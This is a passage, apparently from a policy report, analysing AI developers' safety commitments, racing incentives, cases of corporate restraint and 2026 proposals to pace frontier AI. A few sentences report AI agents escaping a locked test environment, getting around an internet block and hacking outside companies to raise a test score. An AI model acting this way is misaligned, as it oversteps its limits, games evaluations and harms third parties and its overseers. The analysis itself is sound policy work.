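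The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause unless it had the safeguards for a comparable threshold in place. Under the new policy, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. None of these plans requires it to slow down. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

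This case also shows how hard it is to write a clear trigger. Anthropic's example of a doubling is progress that normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year but now multiplies it by 81. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the company's confidential figures that progress had reached 1.97 times the baseline by the summer, which in the same example means multiplying by about 76. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

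METR's review is a stronger outside check than any developer accepted in 2023. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, and it withheld its forecasts for future models. Because the company based its November decision on such forecasts, outsiders cannot judge whether it decided too early or too late.

Anthropic has kept some of the new policy's softer promises. One was a goal to find more ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 1, 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as October 6. The goal was non-binding and required research rather than a delay, so Anthropic could meet it without giving up any sales.

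On November 30 Anthropic took the more costly step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This shows that a developer can hold back without having promised to. But without a promise, nobody outside the company can say how long the pause should last or what would justify ending it.

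### Rivals' conduct in other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what others do. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to releasing only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

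Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's clause, because Google DeepMind did not specify how many organisations had to act or how it would announce a decision not to adopt the protocols.

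Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful can be defended on two grounds. A safeguard that keeps criminals from misusing one model achieves less if they can use another, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the threat of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating. But retaliation works only if it hurts the firm that broke the rules. When OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, much of the harm falls on the public, so a rival that never promised to be careful has little reason to care. The clauses could also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If OpenAI only has to be more protective than a reckless rival, its safeguards could still be weak.

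Developers do not always need an exception. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stronger AI safety commitments, describes three cases in which a company read its own rules in a way that let it release a model:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of its framework, this required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
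- Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance, but at first it relied on the earlier model's evaluations. It later told the Midas Project that it had run additional ones.
- xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.

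The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases do not show how often developers keep their promises. They also do not prove that competition was the reason, since a company may misread a badly written rule. But even a precise trigger does little good if the developer decides whether it applies. xAI had set an exact number and still decided for itself that the number did not apply.

### Scores against earlier pledges

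In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models and to protect their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on these commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

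These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would score zero, and secrecy about security can be sensible. The study also cannot show what difference the commitments made, because it has no comparison group of similar companies that made no such commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Most did, though xAI published its full framework six months late. But the frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from industries where failures can be deadly. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Few companies had specified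 the level of capability at which they would stop development.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria, since a young industry will do badly against standards that other industries developed over decades. The study also graded only the documents, so a developer could score well for a policy it later ignored, or badly for safeguards it used but never described.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) covers developers' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers a D or D−. None of the eight got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, which may influence what it asks the experts to grade. Each letter grade also combines very different practices, and the grades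 predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

In all three assessments, companies do best on promises they can keep by publishing something, and worst on those that would require expensive security or a decision to stop.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had gained access to outside systems without permission. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

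1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same checks.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

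The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It leaves open whether governments should later turn the steps into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

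The companies gave up little by signing the accord. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices. Existing controls had not always been enough, since one OpenAI model had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor reporting to the board could make such warnings harder to ignore.

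Gan applies the racing model described earlier to the accord and concludes that it will not slow developers down. Each developer still gains as much as before from getting ahead, because the accord leaves it free to choose how much computing power goes into research. To estimate the most that the audits might achieve, Gan supposes that they lead every developer to spend more of its computing on safety:

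| Computing for safety | Computing for research | Left for customers | Risk of catastrophe | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | None | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers speed up in this model because better safeguards make speed less dangerous to them. Gan's formulas imply that raising the safety share to 25% would have cut the risk to about 46% if developers had kept research at 50%. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of that reduction.

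Real developers would probably speed up less, because taking computing power from customers would lose them sales, and the risk would be closer to 46%. That is still about 11 times the 4.1% risk under a common rule with the same safety spending. The case for limiting speed therefore does not depend on safety work making developers reckless.

The accord also does not require any increase in safety spending, let alone a fivefold one, so the real effect could be much smaller than in the table. But the model does not measure the direct effects audits can have, such as stopping the release of one faulty system. Audits could also help bring about a later agreement by making it harder to race in secret, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend outside evaluators. However, the accord does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings, so a developer may learn nothing about its rivals.

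### Competition, experience or bad drafting

Companies sometimes weaken safety commitments for reasons other than competition. By 2026, Anthropic had good evidence that its early thresholds were too vague, which was a sound reason to change them. It also strengthened some terms, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to reduce its obligations. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

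Bad drafting also explains part of the change. Anthropic committed to future safeguards before anyone knew whether they were achievable. If a safeguard proved impossible, the promise to pause until it was ready would have required Anthropic to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have redefined the higher safety levels to make them easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

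Neither explanation accounts for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. It may be impossible for any company to defend against the best state hackers, but a company can always stop training a model. Anthropic objected to pausing because others would carry on. It also feared losing its influence over safety, so its motive need not have been profit, but in either case the problem was its rivals. The revisions fit this reading. Anthropic kept the classifiers and added reports and reviews, which delay its models little, and dropped the promise that could have made it fall behind.

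Anthropic also passed over less burdensome commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. If vague thresholds had been the only problem, it could have kept the promise to pause and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. METR's review in November shows that at least one evaluator was willing to examine the evidence. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, which does not promise a pause if a close rival is careless.

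## Companies that did give up AI revenue

Developers have sometimes held back without having promised to, and a few have turned away paying customers whom their rivals were willing to serve. These cases are evidence against the claim that competing firms rarely give up AI revenue. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of its revenue each company gave up, for how long, and whether it earned some of the money back in other ways.

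### Facial recognition

On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest step yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology. Two days later Amazon stopped selling Rekognition, its face-matching software, to police for a year. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition software to US police until a national law governed its use, according to Crockford, of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts.

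None of the three seems to have lost much money. CNBC reported at the time that facial recognition brought IBM little revenue, and ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* notes that the company kept supporting its existing clients. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of the best-known police users of Amazon's Rekognition, paid about $7 a month for it.

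The companies also stood to gain goodwill. The ACLU and dozens of other groups had campaigned against Amazon's sales to government agencies since May 2018, and a person familiar with IBM's decision said it followed more than two years of outside criticism, according to Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020). The goodwill alone may have made it worth leaving a small business that attracted so much hostility.

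Police could still buy facial recognition from other companies. FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition* reports that most departments used lesser-known suppliers anyway, and specialists such as Clearview AI kept selling. Amazon had hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules for everyone, but Congress did not, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban without giving a reason or an end date. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it first sounded. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM said this was not general-purpose facial recognition and was consistent with its 2020 letter.

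### Models held back from release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

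OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019, so delaying the full-size GPT-2 model for nine months cost it no revenue. The delay gave the public limited protection, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI later earned revenue by keeping its next model, GPT-3, private and selling access to it over the internet, which also let it block abusive users.

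Anthropic's first decision to hold back a model may have cost it much more. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei has since said that he also worried about setting off a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already a household name.

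Nobody can say how Claude would have done if it had come first, because Anthropic was small and might not have had the computing power to serve millions of people. But at the end of 2023 Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $100 million and OpenAI's was about $2 billion, so an earlier release that won even a tenth of OpenAI's sales would have tripled Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in 2026, perhaps helped by researchers and customers drawn to its reputation for caution.

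Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic publicly called too risky for general release. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix security flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but said it might pay off in the long run. The restricted release was a striking advertisement for the model, and the partners were the kind of large companies Anthropic most wanted as customers.

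The original restriction lasted about two months. By mid-June Anthropic had released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The research firm Sacra describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable for demanding work in general and limits Mythos to trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic could therefore sell most of what the model could do while withholding the most dangerous part.

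Competitors had also narrowed Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without the rephrasing. The US government still barred foreign nationals from using the two models, which led to the June 12 suspension. The forecasting company FutureSearch says they returned on July 1.

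Those 19 days give some idea of what withholding a model costs, although they were not voluntary. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A longer delay would probably cost more than this suggests, because customers had barely begun to use the new models.

### Refused customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. The rule also covered those companies' subsidiaries abroad. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 5% of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

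The revenue a company gives up by refusing a whole market grows as the company grows. If sales to these customers had grown as fast as the rest of Anthropic's business, they would have been worth about $3.7 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Other developers quickly offered replacements, including Zhipu, a Chinese developer that within days advertised a plan for moving Claude users to its own model. OpenAI had blocked access from China the year before, so Anthropic lost less business to its American rivals than it otherwise would have.

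Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the ban. It said that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models, and some of the customers it turned away were developing such models. It might have lost these customers anyway, because Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of future US rules that could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

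Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better counterexample, because the company had much more to lose and less to gain. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

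The refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), but the label threatened far more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* called such a ban "a death blow". But the Pentagon's formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

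Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in court filings that March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures, which the last column compares with Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, scaled to a full year:

| Possible loss | Estimate | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | About 1% |
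| All public-sector sales, if defence contractors also left | More than $500 million a year | About 3% |
| Sales across the whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | About 16%, if $3 billion |

Anthropic had already lost some business. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in further sales. The dispute also disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

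Anthropic had reasons to describe the damage differently in court and to customers. In court it had to show that the label was doing serious harm. A few days earlier, Amodei had reassured customers that the label did not affect the vast majority of them. The largest losses the executives feared do not appear in the company's accounts, though revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

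The company may have won some customers too. On February 28, the day after the dispute peaked, Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US rankings, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Booth. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so a surge of free downloads can't have made up for much of what it stood to lose.

Anthropic's rivals took the work, and within a day OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract also protected against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. Roytburg reports that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The military therefore kept its access to advanced AI, though Anthropic's refusal made the permitted uses a public issue.

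The dispute was still in the courts that autumn. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its views. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, letting the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Nolan reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By then, Anthropic had held to its two limits for eight months despite the penalties.

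### A postponed listing and stronger internal models

OpenAI has given up something different by not yet selling shares to the public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment. Safety may have been a real reason, since a listed company has to explain every slow quarter to a wider group of shareholders. But it was probably not the only one. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had already mentioned a reported delay until 2027, and private investors' interest in OpenAI's shares had weakened by June.

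The postponement left OpenAI without access to public investors in the year that Anthropic listed. It did not reduce OpenAI's sales or slow its research, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. The delay hardly counts as restraint in AI development, although it may make restraint easier later.

Holding back the strongest models permanently would be a much larger sacrifice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want them to stop training new ones. Several fear that executives will put profits first.

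A developer that keeps a model internal loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code and design the next one. Keeping the model internal could even speed up the race if the developer used the computing power that would have served customers for research. The developer might also recover part of the lost revenue by selling products built with the model, for example in science or mathematics, without giving customers direct access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

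The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow more time for security work on a recent model. Under the models of racing, this kind of restraint is the least likely, because it delays research as well as sales. Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted, so its effect on research and sales is unknown. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

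Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down in its prospectus how willing it is to make real sacrifices for safety. The company's current pause in general releases, announced after it sold its shares, will test that willingness. If the pause lasts many months, it could become the most expensive case so far of a company giving up AI revenue.

### When companies held back

The table lists the cases roughly from least to most expensive, but the order is partly guesswork because only two of the companies' decisions came with a published cost estimate.

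| Case | Revenue given up | Duration | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None | 9 months | Others built similar models |
| IBM and facial recognition, 2020 | Little | Years, but with a narrower scope than it seemed | Specialists kept selling |
| Amazon and police, 2020 | Probably little | No end date | Specialists kept selling |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unknown, probably modest | About 2 months | Rivals soon had similar abilities |
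| Chinese-controlled customers, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Over a year so far | Chinese developers sought the customers |
| First Claude, 2022 | Unknown, possibly most of its early sales | Under a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Pentagon limits, 2026 | At least $150 million a year, with billions at risk | 9 months so far | Rivals took the work |

Large sacrifices of revenue rarely lasted long. The withdrawals that lasted for years involved small lines of business or a limited group of customers. Delaying the first Claude may have been the largest sacrifice relative to the company's size, but the delay lasted less than a year, and by the time Claude was released, a competitor had already shown how much money there was to make.

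Most of the companies could also separate what they refused from the rest of their business. Amazon could stop selling face matching to police without changing its cloud service, and Anthropic could refuse two military uses while selling the same model to banks. Only IBM is known to have ended research as well as sales, and it did so in a field where it earned little. The others generally kept improving their technology, so they could return to the market later or sell something better.

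People outside the normal sales process usually cared about the decision too. Campaigners had criticised sellers of facial recognition for two years. Anthropic's employees had often joined because of its stance on safety, and some might have left if it had given way to the Pentagon. Its founders also control enough votes that investors could not easily overrule them. Refusing the Pentagon would have been harder for a company with indifferent staff and impatient shareholders.

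These conditions make restraint more likely, but they do not make it profitable. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon might punish it and refused anyway, while at least one rival was ready to replace it. A theory in which firms care only about profit explains this refusal poorly, but it better explains why such cases are rare and why no leading developer has given up a large share of its revenue for years.

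### Chemicals and recombinant DNA

Companies in other industries have tried to restrain themselves collectively without waiting for a law. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988, the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care. All members had to commit to improving in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but the association had no real penalties for members that did not follow through.

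King and Lenox tested the code in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that US factories report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the code began, members improved no faster than non-members, with some evidence that they improved more slowly.

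A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by others. The likely explanation is free riding. Each member benefited from the improved reputation whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants, and outsiders could not easily tell which members had.

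The comparison suggests that signing a common code is a poor substitute for being held to it. The code may still have had some effect, which would be hidden if non-members copied its methods. The White House accord of 2026 also lacks penalties, but it provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not require in the years that King and Lenox studied.

Biologists had more success with a voluntary moratorium in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria that might spread cancer-causing genes or resist antibiotics. Almost all scientists appear to have observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed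 that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required similar precautions in the research it funded.

The scientists who paused their work showed real restraint, since they were competing to publish first. But the pause was short, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976.

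In 1977 several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin into bacteria, a step towards a valuable drug. Science magazine reported that year that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the NIH rules by using carrier DNA that had not yet received final certification. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach came only two years after Asilomar, once there was more to gain, though a single breach does not show that the rules failed.

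### Technologies people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough. Her many counterexamples include recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She also cites vaccines against group A streptococcus. US regulators stopped human trials of these vaccines for about three decades, although the bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace finds the genetic modification of humans especially telling, because countries have barely pursued it despite its possible advantages and without any formal agreement.

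Grace also questions whether dangerous AI is as profitable as it looks. If a system has a good chance of killing the people who build it, they have a selfish reason not to build it. This is the reasoning behind the assurance game, and it depends on developers believing in the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is small, or that it can manage the risk better than its rivals, will still expect to gain from building the system.

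Her examples are strong evidence that valuable technologies are not inevitable, since societies can forgo them. They are weaker evidence that competing companies restrain themselves, because much of the restraint came from laws, regulators, courts and public opposition. A biotechnology company that does not offer cloned babies is usually obeying the law or avoiding a scandal, and its rivals face the same obstacles.

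### Restraint that leaves no record

A list of public cases probably misses many decisions to hold back. A manager who drops a risky product at an early meeting has no reason to announce it, and the company may not want competitors to know what it considered. Google had an advanced chatbot well before ChatGPT, but executives repeatedly refused to release it, partly because of safety and fairness concerns. The Wall Street Journal described the disputes in 2023, after two of the engineers behind the chatbot left to start their own company. The public might never have learned about the disputes if those engineers had stayed.

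Public cases may also make restraint look less costly than it is, because companies have the most reason to publicize decisions that earn them goodwill. They may make companies' motives look nobler than they were, since a company can present a weak product or a lack of computing power as caution. Google's motives for its refusal are hard to separate, because a chatbot that invented facts could also have damaged the company's reputation and search business.

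Surveys of launched products leave out products that companies considered and rejected. Researchers would need internal records of those products, including the revenue companies expected from them at the time. Such figures rarely become public unless companies are forced to disclose them. Anthropic's executives publicly estimated the financial cost of the Pentagon dispute only because the company went to court.

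## What an agreement to slow down would need

Several developers say they would slow down if their rivals did too. An agreement could make this possible if it included every important rival, let each company check that the others were complying, and made the consequences of cheating outweigh the gains.

Anthropic's research institute has listed similar conditions, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. The Future of Life Institute proposed no such terms in 2023 when it asked developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

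A company may prefer to stay out of an agreement. In Gan's racing model, a developer expects a payoff of 2.24 if it races while its two rivals hold back, but only 1.59 if it joins them. The rivals can make refusing less attractive if the agreement takes effect only once all three have signed, because a developer that refuses gets 0.48 when everyone races. It might still refuse, betting that the other two would go ahead without it, since they would each get 0.54 by holding back together rather than 0.48. But that two-company agreement would be hard to sustain, because either company could raise its own payoff to 1.01 by leaving.

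### How quickly rivals must detect cheating

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows why detection matters. Each quarter, a firm earns *a* = 3 if both firms hold back, *c* = 4 if it secretly races while the other holds back, and *d* = 2 if both race. Suppose each firm holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races permanently. A cheater earns 4 a quarter until its rival finds out and 2 a quarter after that.

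Let *k* be the number of quarters before the rival finds out. Let δ (delta) be how much a firm values a payoff next quarter compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

δ^*k* ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

The right-hand side is what a firm gains each quarter by cheating, divided by what it loses each quarter once its rival retaliates. Here that is 1 divided by 2, or one half. If each firm thinks there is a 20% chance every quarter that the contest will end, δ is 0.8. The total payoffs are then:

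| Rival detects cheating after | Keeping the agreement | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 15 | 12.0 |
| 3 quarters | 15 | 14.9 |
| 4 quarters | 15 | 15.9 |
| 8 quarters | 15 | 18.3 |

Without a fine, the agreement holds if firms detect cheating within nine months but breaks if detection takes a year. A fine can make up for slow detection. If detection takes a year, a fine of about 2.2 points is enough to deter cheating. If it takes two years, the fine has to be about 20 points, because the cheater has more time to profit and pays the fine later.

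Two features of AI make these conditions harder to meet. First, a cheater may keep some of its lead after its rivals retaliate. If it still earns 2.5 a quarter instead of 2, rivals have to detect the cheating within one quarter. Second, firms care less about future retaliation if they expect the contest to be over soon. If δ falls to 0.6, they again have to detect cheating within a quarter, and below 0.5 even that is too slow. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain before any firm believes it is close to a decisive lead.

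### From a letter to a waiting period

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios). A week later, employees of leading developers published the petition mentioned earlier, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company (Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

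The signatories asked for a way to check and enforce a limit, but did not propose a limit. Asking for this cost their employers nothing, and it was a sensible place to start because companies cannot keep to an agreement that nobody can verify.

In September, Amodei argued that developers had to start slowing down because he worried that AI was speeding up AI research and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. His plan would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, which would make any later limits verifiable. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. An evaluator with this access might notice a forbidden training run within days, while a rival might not learn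 of it until the model was released.

The next two steps were common limits for companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments. In his November sequel, Amodei turned the plan for democratic countries into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower progress at the frontier.

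The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had earlier mentioned a pre-training delay without giving its length, and has now said it will put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded the delay.

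Some people who want much stronger limits were unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the plan in the first version of *We Must Pace the Frontier* to a driver who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon instead of stopping. After seeing the 14-day figure, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50 (Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He considers a case in which Claude takes six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

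Gan's model gives some support to this criticism. The risk of catastrophe was still 47% under a common rule that could add at most 12 months, compared with 6% under the much stricter rule that the developers would jointly choose. But a short wait can be useful as a trial. If evaluators cannot tell whether Anthropic kept a new model out of its research for two weeks, they probably could not enforce a three-month wait across the industry.

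### Choosing what to measure

On November 30, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree on how far AI may surpass people and put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". But they named no outside verifier or government overseer, as The Rupture Brief notes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

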